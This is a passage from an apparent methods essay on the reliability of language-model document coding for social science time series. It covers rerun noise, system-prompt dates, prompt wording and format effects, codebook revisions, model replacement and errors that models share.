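| 0.518 | Protest size, GPT-4 | 202 | 1.4 points |

The immigration and protest-size labels had more than two categories, so the last two rows show only what the same reliability would mean for a yes/no variable. Even in the bottom row, where one label in five changes, the yearly share typically moves by 1.4 points. That is less than the chance difference between two samples of 1,000 documents, about 1.9 points, and far less than the six points from the hypothetical change of coder. A reliability of 0.518 is a concern for a researcher who needs the label of a particular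 document, but it would do much less harm to a yearly total.

Years with few documents are an exception. With 40 documents instead of 1,000, a reliability of 0.934 still implies a typical gap of 2.6 points. Splitting data by country or party often produces years that small. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera similarly note that a few changed labels on influential observations can noticeably change a regression result. In a trend line, the influential years are usually the first and last.

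The table also assumes that the flips are independent. A group that has run its coder ten times can test this by comparing the ten shares for each year. If they vary much more than the table implies, something is shifting many labels within a run in the same direction. But ten runs on the same afternoon cannot reveal a cause that stayed constant all afternoon, as some of the most likely causes would.

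### Repeats months apart

The best-known test of coding over longer intervals is a 2024 paper by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, Barrie and colleagues reran the same labelling tasks with the same models over several months. The labels varied substantially, which affected the estimates in later analyses and their statistical significance. Crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, also repeated the coding over a similar period. The language models' labels varied more than the crowd workers' labels, except for those from a Llama model installed on the researchers' own hardware, which varied less.

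Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison set several different models against a single pool of crowd workers, which will naturally look steadier than a collection of models. A fair test would use several pools, or perhaps three new research assistants every month, and nobody knows whether people would still look steadier under those conditions. They also argue that the Llama result points to a difference between hosted and open-weight models rather than between models and people.

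Both objections seem right, but neither removes the monthly variation in the hosted models. A trend depends on whether the same model name gives the same yearly share when run in January and in June, and the hosted models in that paper did not reliably give the same labels. Whether people would have coded more consistently matters little here. A single run each month cannot separate ordinary noise from a change at the provider, because either could make the results differ between months. Researchers need several runs in each month to compare the spread within months to the spread between them.

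Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, tracked twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024. They asked the models about the election rather than having them code documents, combining 573 questions with 22 prompt variations for more than 12,000 queries. Some questions should have had the same answer throughout the campaign, so a change in those answers pointed to a change in the model rather than in the news.

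Some answers drifted gradually and others shifted abruptly. Cen and colleagues could match some of the changes to updates that the companies had announced, but others had no known explanation. They describe the changes they looked at as often mild but persistent across questions. It is unclear whether these shifts would have changed how the models code documents. Tightening a model's safeguards on election topics, for example, might change its answers about candidates while barely affecting its ability to tell whether an article mentions police.

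### Time of day

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether the performance of a model that should stay the same changes over time. They gave the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, at a temperature of 1, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632 and did not drift over the three months.

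Tschisgale and Wulff then split the series into regular cycles of different lengths. Six cycles, from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days long, passed their test for significance. Together they explained about 20 percent of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and the score differed by up to 0.139 between the combined cycle's highest and lowest points. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may take shortcuts when their servers are busy, such as switching to a compressed version of the model, but the study did not test this explanation.

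The study's results give reason to doubt the cycles. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260. If every answer were an independent draw, averages of ten would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The reported strengths of the six cycles imply that the averages had a variance of about 0.0069, which leaves very little for the time of day to explain. The significance test also compared each of some 87 cycle lengths with its own 5 percent threshold, so about four would pass by chance alone. The study is fairly good evidence that this snapshot did not drift on this problem during those three months, but weak evidence that its performance follows the working week.

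If the cycles are real, they would affect a group that codes one wave on Tuesday afternoon and the next on Sunday night. Weekly averages barely moved, so spreading each wave evenly over a full week, as Tschisgale and Wulff recommend, would remove most of the problem. They also cite two earlier studies that found changes over time, one in monthly radiology tests and one in physics problem scores after six weeks, but neither involved coding documents in an archive.

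A model snapshot that shows no drift for three months may still drift later. The one that Tschisgale and Wulff tested has the same name as the snapshot whose measured behaviour apparently changed between May and June 2026.

### Hidden dates

Many models receive a *system prompt*, a block of instructions placed before the user's text, and it often contains today's date. The user of a hosted model may never see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether the date changes the answers. They ran nine open-weight models on questions whose answers do not depend on the date, changing only the date in the system prompt to each day of 2024.

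On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 2.5 points higher on the best date than on the worst on average, and the largest gap was 6 points. On mathematical word problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning, the average gap was 7.75 points and the largest was 14.4. These gaps compare the two most extreme days of a year, so two ordinary days would differ by much less. For the smaller of the two Llama 3.1 models, on a broad test of knowledge, the standard deviation was 0.78 percent of the average accuracy when the date changed, 0.78 percent when the system prompt was reworded, and 0.61 percent when the batch size changed.

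A date's effect on one model was essentially unrelated to its effect on another model, or on the same model with a different set of questions. A group therefore can't look up a safe day for coding.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested a hosted model, the November 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.1, on three sets of multiple-choice questions from December 3 to 9, 2025. They set the temperature to 0, turned reasoning off, and ran each set twice a day. The two runs of a set on the same day always gave the same score, but scores varied by up to 4 percent between days. A researcher who reran the model only on the same day would have seen no variation in its scores.

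GPT-5.1's perfect same-day agreement is consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's finding, even though the Feynman request produced 80 different texts. Answers to multiple-choice questions are very short, so rounding has few chances to change them. Yes/no coding without reasoning is more like answering those questions than writing a biography. But the GPT-5.1 test covered one hosted model for one week, and it measured accuracy rather than the share of documents given a code.

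If the provider inserts the date into the system prompt, waves coded a year apart have different prompts even when the group reuses the one it saved. With a downloaded model, the group can remove the date from the template or set it to the same day for every wave. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend doing one or the other and reporting any date used. With a hosted model, the group may not be able to do either, but it could recode a few hundred documents on several different days before trusting a single day's result.

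### Errors that every run repeats

Even a perfect retest, over any interval, shows only that the coder gives the same answers, not that they are correct. Lin and Zhang class the reliability of GPT-4's labels for police presence as excellent, but when they compared labels from the same simple style of prompt with human coding, GPT-4's accuracy was 84 percent and its F1 only 0.63. Licht's local models would return nearly the same scores on every run, yet on recordings of Canadian parliamentary debates, even the best model in the study, one of Google's, produced scores that correlated with the average human rating at only 0.456.

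The experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers shows how a repeatable error can affect a trend. They gave the models each immigration statement without a party name and with the name of each of four Austrian parties inserted, leaving the rest of the statement unchanged. Adding the name of the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points. Adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. The effect appeared in each model analyzed separately, including the Llama models whose labels matched almost perfectly across repeated runs.

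If older manifestos in an archive rarely named the party and newer ones named it in every paragraph, the Freedom Party's statements would seem to become more hostile to immigration even if their content stayed the same. Every rerun would show the same trend, with only small differences between runs.

Combining runs would not have removed the error either. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers took the majority label across the ten runs, it agreed with human coders' labels no better than the labels from single runs did. The highest average alpha between any model and the human coders was 0.56. The human labels may be wrong too, and party names also swayed the people in the original Austrian experiment, though only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party did.

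## Rewording the prompt or revising the codebook

A research group has little control over rounding errors or hidden dates, but it writes its own prompt and usually rewrites it several times. In the invented series of policy documents, the group might paraphrase "Does this document contain a binding obligation?" as "Decide whether this document imposes a binding obligation," which keeps the meaning the same. It might change the format by listing "no" before "yes" or by sending six documents in one request. Or it might change the definition by also counting duties that begin only when a minister signs a later order. Only a change of definition should alter the labels, because it changes which documents count as cases. In experiments, however, all three kinds of change have altered labels.

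### Paraphrases

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure how much a prompt's wording affects the labels. The researcher divides the prompt into a task description and an output instruction, such as to answer 0 or 1. A separate paraphrasing model rewrites only the description, so that differences in answer format do not count as differences in judgment. The paraphrasing model's temperature controls how far each version differs from the original. Barrie and colleagues used 25 temperatures and generated ten versions at each. The coding model then labels the same sample of up to 500 documents with every version. For each temperature, the method treats the ten versions as ten coders and computes Krippendorff's alpha among them.

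Agreement should fall at high temperatures, where the paraphrases can be garbled. The warning sign is an alpha below 0.8 among paraphrases that still make sense. Barrie and colleagues tried the method on twelve coding tasks, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Alpha fell quickly even under mild paraphrasing on some tasks, which tended to have a vaguely defined category or documents that lacked the information needed. A newer OpenAI model was more stable on three of the four worst tasks.

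An alpha of 0.8 between two prompt wordings does not guarantee that they produce similar yearly shares. If a model codes the same 1,000 policy documents with each wording, and 30 percent of all the labels are yes, an alpha of 0.8 means that the labels differ on about 84 documents. As with reruns, differences that go either way at random typically move the yearly share by less than a point. If they all go the same way, one wording produces a share of 25.8 percent and the other 34.2 percent. Alpha is the same in both cases, so a group that tracks a share should also compare the shares that each wording produces.

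Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated*, wrote ten formal and ten conversational paraphrases of the prompt by hand and measured how well they agreed. The paper calls this inter-prompt reliability, the percentage of documents that get the same label under two wordings, averaged over all pairs of wordings. GPT-4o mini and the smallest Llama 3.1 model coded two sets of texts at temperature 0.

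In one task, the models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. GPT-4o mini got 404 right with its best wording and 273 with its worst. The best wording was an instruction to examine the question's meaning and identify the answer type, while the worst was a question about what kind of answer the asker would expect. The Llama model's accuracy ranged from 39 to 76 percent depending on the wording.

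In the other task, the models rated 1,200 fact-checked statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Wording seemed to matter much less. Liu's accuracy score, which gives partial credit for near misses, had a standard deviation of only about 0.005 across wordings. Liu's explanation is that the models relied on what they had learned in training, so they gave the same wrong answer however the question was worded.

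That partial credit makes the models look more accurate and more consistent across wordings than they were. If the six ratings are evenly spaced, a coder that gave every statement the same middle rating would score 0.70, and the Llama model averaged 0.709. When Liu counted only exact matches, accuracy fell to about 30 percent, and pairs of wordings agreed on 46 to 71 percent of the statements, so wording did change many ratings. But two wordings that agree on 71 percent of statements, when each is right on about 30 percent, must give the same wrong rating to at least 41 percent. A prompt stability score would count all of those as agreement.

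Liu suggests coding each document with several wordings and taking the majority label. On the question-sorting task, this raised average agreement for GPT-4o mini from 0.71 with single wordings to 0.95 with groups of ten. Some of that gain may come from overlap, since two groups of ten drawn from the same twenty wordings usually have several in common. As with repeated runs, voting doesn't correct errors that the wordings share.

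### Changes of format

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) kept the definitions the same and varied only the prompt format. They had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They requested the two labels together, in either order, or in separate prompts. They presented tweets singly or in batches of six, with or without a request for a confidence score. Each model coded every tweet three times in each of the twelve resulting formats.

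Repeating the same format gave a median kappa (a close relative of Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.91. Changing the format while keeping the model lowered it to 0.76. On average, batching lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 points, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3. The direction of the effect could vary by model, as batching raised the hate speech share in three models and lowered it in four.

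The standard deviation of the share was less than 0.4 points between repeated runs and about 5.6 points between formats. The difference between the shares from two formats picked at random would have a standard deviation of about 7.9 points. Switching to batches of documents halfway through a series to save money could therefore shift the share as much as the invented change of coder, which shifted it by six points.

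People are sensitive to format too. Across five versions of the same task given to human raters, the standard deviation was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Across the six comparable formats given to the models, it was 4.6 and 5.1, though the comparison is rough because the versions were not identical. Asking both questions together lowered the share that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7. Testing a format on people therefore can't tell researchers how it will affect their model. Offensive language is a more subjective category than many, and Reiter and colleagues caution that the effects may be smaller for more factual tasks.

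Changing the order of a codebook's entries can change a model's labels even when the entries themselves stay the same. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four small open-weight models sort political events from news reports into 15 categories, with a codebook in the prompt. Reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2 percent of the labels on a test set of 312 events, or about 66 events, while accuracy went from 0.619 to 0.625. A group that checked only accuracy would have missed the changed labels.

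Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, had Llama 3.1 models classify 816 biomedical abstracts by type of contribution, and tested the effect of reordering the answer options and reversing the question. These changes altered 10.5 to 25.4 percent of the smallest model's labels and, on average, a little over 5 percent of the largest model's. The rarest category was generally the least stable. Li then used the labels to test whether papers reporting a technical advance gain fewer citations than papers reporting a new finding. With the smallest model's original labels, technical advances gained about 6 percent fewer citations, a gap that was not statistically significant. One reordering of the options made the gap about 28 percent and significant, and another made it 7 percent.

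A group might ask the model to explain its labels simply to make them easier to check, though doing so also changes the prompt's format. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) tested 16 prompt designs with three older models and found that the models followed instructions better when asked to explain their labels, but that the mix of labels changed.

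### Changes of definition

A fuller codebook usually helps. The codebook in the experiment by He and colleagues separates events described in mostly the same words. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. The models' average F1 was 0.457 when the prompt contained only the category names. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and worked examples and rules for confusing cases raised it to 0.633.

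Better scores do not show that the models followed the definitions. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), a study of political science codebooks, warns that a model may instead rely on the idea of a concept that it formed in training. The study tested this by shuffling the names, so that the definition of a protest, for example, appeared under the name "mobilize". A model that followed the written definitions would have answered "mobilize" for a protest. With the fullest codebook, F1 against the shuffled names was only 0.081. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because parts of the prompt still used the original names, which contradicted the shuffled ones. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow definitions better.

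When a group deliberately redefines its variable, the language model may still rely on its own idea of an obligation. A new rule about ministerial orders may then change few labels, and the group could wrongly conclude that duties in these orders are rare. Reading the documents whose labels changed, and some that should have changed but didn't, would reveal the problem.

### One experiment with all three kinds of change

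Camuffo and colleagues asked a model to choose between the same two descriptions of a business, A and B, and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. They report that small design choices changed the probability of choosing A by 12 to 85 percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Kind of change | Shift in the probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Paraphrase | 3 points (not significant) |
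| Turning verbs into nouns | Paraphrase | 17 points |
| Restructuring the clauses | Paraphrase | 8 to 28 points |
| Saying that a famous person, not an unknown one, backs the business | Added context | 13 points |
| Answering as a founder instead of an investor | Added context | 16 points |
| Answering as an environmental activist instead of an investor | Added context | 69 points |
| Answering as an environmental activist instead of a founder | Added context | 85 points |
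| Asking which is "better written" instead of "more likely to succeed" | Definition | 13 points |

Asking which business was the "better idea" instead of which was more likely to succeed moved the probability by only 0.3 points, although the two questions differ in meaning. Restructuring the clauses of a single question moved it by up to 28 points, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much the meaning changed. The largest figures come from changing the role, which arguably asks a different question.

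Each of these figures measures how one model's answer about one pair of texts moved, not how a yearly share changed. The answer for a pair that is easy for the model might not move at all. If 5 percent of a group's documents shifted by 85 points and the rest did not shift, the yearly share would move by about four points, which would still be larger than many of the real changes that researchers hope to detect.

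### Effects that depend on the model

Published advice on prompts would be more useful if a given change had the same effect everywhere. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using the same hardware and prompt templates for six open-weight models and four political coding tasks. The tasks were to rate speakers' approval of proposals in debates among European Union ministers, identify how near or distant European Parliament speeches made climate impacts seem, judge the tone of US economic news, and sort New Zealand parliamentary speeches by topic.

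They compared a standard prompt with one that told the model it was an expert political scientist and one that told it to reason step by step. Averaged over the models, neither addition had much effect, but individual results varied widely. On the climate task, step-by-step reasoning raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 from 0.57 to 0.64, while the expert role lowered it to 0.23. On economic news, step-by-step reasoning lowered the F1 of DeepSeek R1 from 0.71 to 0.47. Adding labelled examples raised the F1 of DeepSeek R1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on the climate task, but it slightly lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that had scored highest without examples.

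The smaller differences may be chance, since only about 110 of the 1,037 climate sentences mention environmental impacts and only about 45 reach the last of the task's three questions. A fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is probably too large to be chance. McLaren and colleagues conclude that interactions between the model, the task and the prompt matter more than the average effect of any one choice. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), a test of common prompt choices on two social science tasks, likewise found that performance varied with all three, and it recommends a separate validation for each project.

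When a series is coded over time, testing a prompt on one model does not show how well it will work on the next. A group that keeps its prompt after switching models may find that wording chosen to suppress false alarms now causes missed cases.

### A better prompt in the middle of a series

Suppose the policy group's first prompt has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. After the first wave, the group adds a rule that "should" does not create an obligation. Specificity rises to 0.98 and sensitivity stays the same, so the new prompt is more accurate. Meanwhile, the true share of documents with an obligation rises from 20 to 23 percent.

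| Prompt used | First year (true share 20%) | Second year (true share 23%) | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt for both years | 20.0% | 22.3% | +2.3 points |
| Old prompt, then new prompt | 20.0% | 19.9% | −0.1 points |
| New prompt for both years | 17.6% | 19.9% | +2.3 points |

If the group uses the improved prompt only for the second year, the entire rise is hidden. In the first year, the old prompt's false alarms happened to cancel out its missed obligations. The new rule removes most of the false alarms, so the second year is undercounted. Using either prompt for both years recovers about three quarters of the real change, and the improved prompt recovers only slightly more than the flawed one.

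### Freezing the prompt or revising it

The table gives good reason to freeze a flawed prompt. If its error rates are the same every year, the flaw shrinks the trend slightly and does little other harm. Freezing also guards against unintentional bias, since a group that revises its prompt after seeing the results may keep the revisions that sharpen the trend it expected. McLaren and colleagues add that repeated revision fits the prompt to whichever labelled documents the group checks it against. They recommend either giving the model the human coders' codebook unchanged or setting aside some gold labels and using them only once, after the last revision.

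Freezing a flawed prompt makes sense only if the flaw has the same effect every year. Reiter and colleagues make the same point about fixed formats, which protect comparisons over time only if their effect stays constant. In the earlier example of an archive that shifted from strategy papers to guidance notes, the coder's false alarms on "should" raised the coded share by four points while the true share stayed at 20 percent. If the new rule gave the coder a specificity of 0.98 on both kinds of document, the coded share would be 17.6 percent every year. That level is too low, but the rule would remove the false trend, which freezing the prompt would have preserved.

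A frozen prompt also no longer keeps the series comparable when the model changes, because error rates depend on both the prompt and the model. With a hosted model, freezing the prompt therefore works only until the provider retires the model snapshot.

Revising the prompt and recoding every earlier year avoids a break in the series, if the group still has the documents. This is often inexpensive. Barrie and colleagues put the cost of about 3.1 million labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo at $158. Most of their texts were short, though, and long documents or models that reason at length cost more. Because recoding changes published figures, the group should keep the old series available and say what it changed.

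The group can use gold labels from early and late years to decide whether to freeze the old prompt or recode the past. If the old prompt's sensitivity and specificity are similar in both periods, freezing it and noting the flaw is reasonable. If they differ between periods, the group should revise the prompt and recode the past. Improving the prompt and applying it only from the next wave onward takes the least effort, but the group should avoid it.

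Gold labels cannot settle a change of definition in the same way. If the group starts to count duties that depend on a minister's later order, the true share changes, and gold labels made under the old rule no longer apply. The old and new series can both be correct, but they measure different things. The group would need to code every year under the new definition before comparing years, and it could continue the old series for readers who rely on it.

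## Replacing the model, and how far models agree

A research group can keep its prompt and codebook fixed, but it has to switch models when the provider retires the one it uses. The usual check is to run the new model on some earlier documents and compare its labels with those of the old model or human coders. If most of the labels match, the group continues the series. But labels that match can both be wrong, and the few that differ can still change the yearly share of documents in a category.

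### People and models on 14 tasks

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave people and models the same texts and written instructions. They took one yes/no category, such as whether a passage concerns fiscal policy, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. Thirteen models coded the texts, from Mistral 7B (released May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Nakamura, Tan and Yean also coded them, working separately and without discussing difficult cases.

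Agreement among the three people varied widely by task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. In the seven tasks where alpha was above 0.4, the people averaged 0.61 with each other, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the people averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

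Raw agreement allows a comparison of all three kinds of pair. These approximate figures follow from the averages in the study:

| Pair of coders | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 87% | 75% |
| Two models | 88% | 85% |
| A person and a model | 86% | 77% |

A model and a person agree about as often as two people do, and Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coding on quality alone. On the less reliable tasks, though, two models agree much more often than two people or a model and a person do. Models may apply vague instructions more consistently than people, or they may share a reading of the category that people don't, and either could explain the agreement rates. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), a study of changes in the meaning of scientific terms, found a similar gap in one of its two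 fields, with an average kappa of 0.48 among three models and 0.37 between two experts.

The human benchmark in the 14 tasks was also fairly easy to match, because the human coders had no training or pilot round and worked from codebooks that GPT-5.5 had helped to reconstruct from the published articles. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more, so they repeated the comparison on three other studies with detailed codebooks. In one, six original coders had sorted sentences from party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. Those coders agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.45, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them at about 0.44.

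Online crowd workers agreed less with the three human coders than the models did. The study recruited 165 workers to code 20 texts each, half from the texts on which models agreed most and half from those on which they agreed least. Across the 14 tasks, the workers' average alpha with the human coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. The models were closer to the human coders in 11 tasks, and the workers were closer in the other three.

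### Where the disagreements fall

Models disagree more often on texts that also divide people. In the more reliable tasks, two different models gave different labels to about 8 percent of the texts on which all three people agreed and about 27 percent of those on which the people split. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 9 and 26 percent.

Five political scientists with relevant doctorates coded 20 texts from either the climate security task or the fiscal policy task. Pairs of them agreed 93 percent of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60 percent on those where the models agreed least. One of the contested climate texts describes global warming as threatening "the very survival of our people" in the Maldives. Coders had to decide whether language about survival is enough to make climate change a security issue.

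Disagreement among models is only partly concentrated in the texts on which people disagreed. In the more reliable tasks, the people were unanimous on 565 of the 700 texts, so these texts still account for a little over half of the models' disagreement.

If vague instructions cause disagreement, better ones should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a task about advice to US presidents during Cold War crises, in which coders decide whether a text is mainly about an adversary's politics or its military. The revised codebook had clearer definitions, rules for mixed cases and example passages. Alpha among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with those coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two of the weakest models, did worse with the longer instructions.

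The rise among the people is hard to interpret because they were coding the same texts a second time, and one of them had written the revision. The crowd experiment avoids this problem because different workers used each version. The chance that two workers gave different answers to the same text fell from 42 to 29 percent. The workers' agreement with the three human coders rose only from 60 to 66 percent, which could be due to chance.

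Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, also found gains from clearer instructions. In six management research tasks, guidelines that annotators had refined through rounds of discussion raised agreement between models and people (kappa) by 0.1 to 0.5 over guidelines written in one go. The comparison somewhat favours the refined guidelines, because the human annotators followed them when labelling.

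A clear codebook makes a later change of model less risky because it leaves fewer doubtful documents for the new model to code differently. The group should clarify the codebook before the series begins, since revising it between waves causes prompt-version drift. A revision that raises agreement is not necessarily better. For example, coding every unclear document as "no" would raise agreement, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that it could make the measure less valid.

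### Errors that models share

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared models' errors directly, using researchers' gold labels. Their measure is the *Jaccard overlap*. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the sets of documents that two models get wrong, the overlap is

$$J_{ab} = \frac{|E_a \cap E_b|}{|E_a \cup E_b|}$$

The error overlap between two models is the number of documents that both get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. It is 1 if the models make errors on exactly the same documents and 0 if they have no errors in common. Two models that each make 100 errors and share 68 of them have an overlap of 68/132, or 0.52.

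That is the average overlap Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found between pairs of *decoders*, text-generating models such as GPT, Gemma and Llama, when sorting politicians' tweets into civil and uncivil. On a task about threats, the average was 0.63. Independent errors would have given about 0.13 and 0.12, respectively. The tweet comparison included one model twice, with different prompts, which raises the average a little, but the five decoders in the threat task were all different models.

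They also tested RoBERTa, a smaller and older kind of model called an encoder, after training it on gold labels. Its overlap with the decoders was only 0.24 for tweets and 0.27 for threats. All five decoders mislabelled the same 298 tweets, 10.3 percent of the total, and RoBERTa labelled 182 of these correctly.

Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

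$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the invented series of policy documents, suppose two coders each wrongly mark 10 percent of the 800 documents without an obligation as having one. If their errors are independent, they both mark 8 of the same documents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both mark about 34, and anyone who treats their agreement as confirmation will accept all 34 errors.

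Choosing the second model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal activations. The average error correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9 percent) than within them (9.8 percent). With a second method of reading the activations, the share was higher across families (8.9 percent) than within them (8.4 percent).

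Voting has the same limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

Very consistent answers can be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 had answered 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of its answers to a question were the same, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Ding also found signs that GPT and Claude models tend to choose the same wrong answers. These questions are much harder than most document coding, so the error rate doesn't carry over, but agreement within or between models still doesn't prove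 that a code is correct.

Shared errors matter less to a group that is replacing its model. If the old and new models miss the same 40 obligations and raise the same 40 false alarms, the swap doesn't change the yearly share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company share more of their errors, which is a modest argument for choosing a successor from the same family. High agreement between the old and new models is reasonable evidence that the series is continuous, but little evidence that it is accurate.

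### Ambiguous texts and mistaken models

Nakamura and colleagues and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera both found that coders have trouble with the same documents, but they explain this differently. Nakamura and colleagues emphasise texts and rules that allow more than one defensible label. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera allow for ambiguity but also point to blind spots that models acquire from overlapping training text. Either cause would make several models mislabel the same documents, and each study can only partly separate the two.

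Nakamura and colleagues treat no label as correct, so they cannot observe errors directly. The most informative texts in their study are those on which people agree, because ambiguity is less likely to explain a model's different label there. When two human coders agreed, the third gave the same label about 93 percent of the time in the more reliable tasks, and the average model did so about 89 percent of the time. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were about 84 and 81 percent. This suggests that models make some errors of their own on clear texts, but not many. The averages include older, weaker models, so the gap between recent models and human coders is probably smaller.

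People and models will also disagree on a passage that has one right label if finding it takes specialist knowledge, so difficulty would produce the same pattern as ambiguity. The experts' disagreement counts against difficulty as the explanation for two of the tasks, and the revised codebook counts against it for one. The study does not settle the question for the other 11.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used gold labels to compare five decoders with RoBERTa, a different kind of model. In the threat task, all five decoders mislabelled the same 40 percent of the texts with the gold label "yes", but RoBERTa labelled more than half of those correctly. People's labels for these texts must follow some pattern that a model can learn, so the texts are not hopelessly ambiguous. RoBERTa did worse than the decoders on texts with the gold label "unclear". It mislabelled 82 percent of them, compared with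 52 percent for the best decoder, and correctly labelled only one of the 44 that all the decoders got wrong. This may be because the category has no firm boundary, but RoBERTa also had few examples to learn from, since there were only 120 such texts.

Even the "yes" result does not prove that the decoders misread the texts. RoBERTa learned from examples labelled by people, while the decoders had written definitions and at most a few examples. If the human coders followed a convention missing from the codebook, RoBERTa could learn it but the decoders could not. The codebook would then be at fault, although the decoders would appear to share a weakness. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept that agreement between models cannot separate the two causes without gold labels. Even with gold labels, someone has to read the disputed texts carefully to tell them apart.

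Agreement with human coders can mislead in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a model's measured agreement with human labels depends on both its true accuracy and how often it makes the same mistakes as the coders. A new model can therefore score higher than the old one because it shares more of the coders' errors.

For a trend, the direction of the disagreement matters more than its cause. If 50 of a year's 1,000 documents are ambiguous, and the old model codes them as "no" and the new one as "yes", the yearly share of "yes" rises by five points although neither model has made a mistake. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the share as a range that allows either label for such documents.

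### From one version to the next

A group often replaces a model with the next version from the same company, expecting it to be at least as good. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested this expectation by having models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. They kept the prompts fixed and ran successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models on two collections that people had already graded. With one prompt, the model graded the passage directly. With the other, it scored the passage against a list of questions, and a rule turned those scores into a grade.

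Newer versions were not reliably better, and whether a new model improved on the old one could depend on the prompt. On the first collection, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones from 55.8 to 35.6 percent with the direct prompt, but raised it from 39.0 to 45.1 percent with the question-based prompt.

Yu and colleagues then counted the passages that an older version had graded correctly and a newer one had not. They call these *regressions*, a term unrelated to the statistical method. GPT-5 Mini's regression rate with the direct prompt was 28.0 percent. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it cannot be, because accuracy fell by at least 20 points on each collection and 28 percent of the older model's correct grades would be at most 17 points. The rate must be a share of all passages,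 so GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the passages its predecessor had graded correctly.

Replacing a model can introduce new errors even when accuracy improves. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite raised accuracy by 7.3 points on one collection and 3.1 on the other, but in 5.7 percent of passages the newer model was wrong where the older one had been right. For accuracy to rise, it must have corrected more passages than that. So between about 15 and 19 percent of the grades changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, much more than the net change in accuracy.

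| Replacement (direct prompt) | Passages graded correctly before and wrongly after |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |

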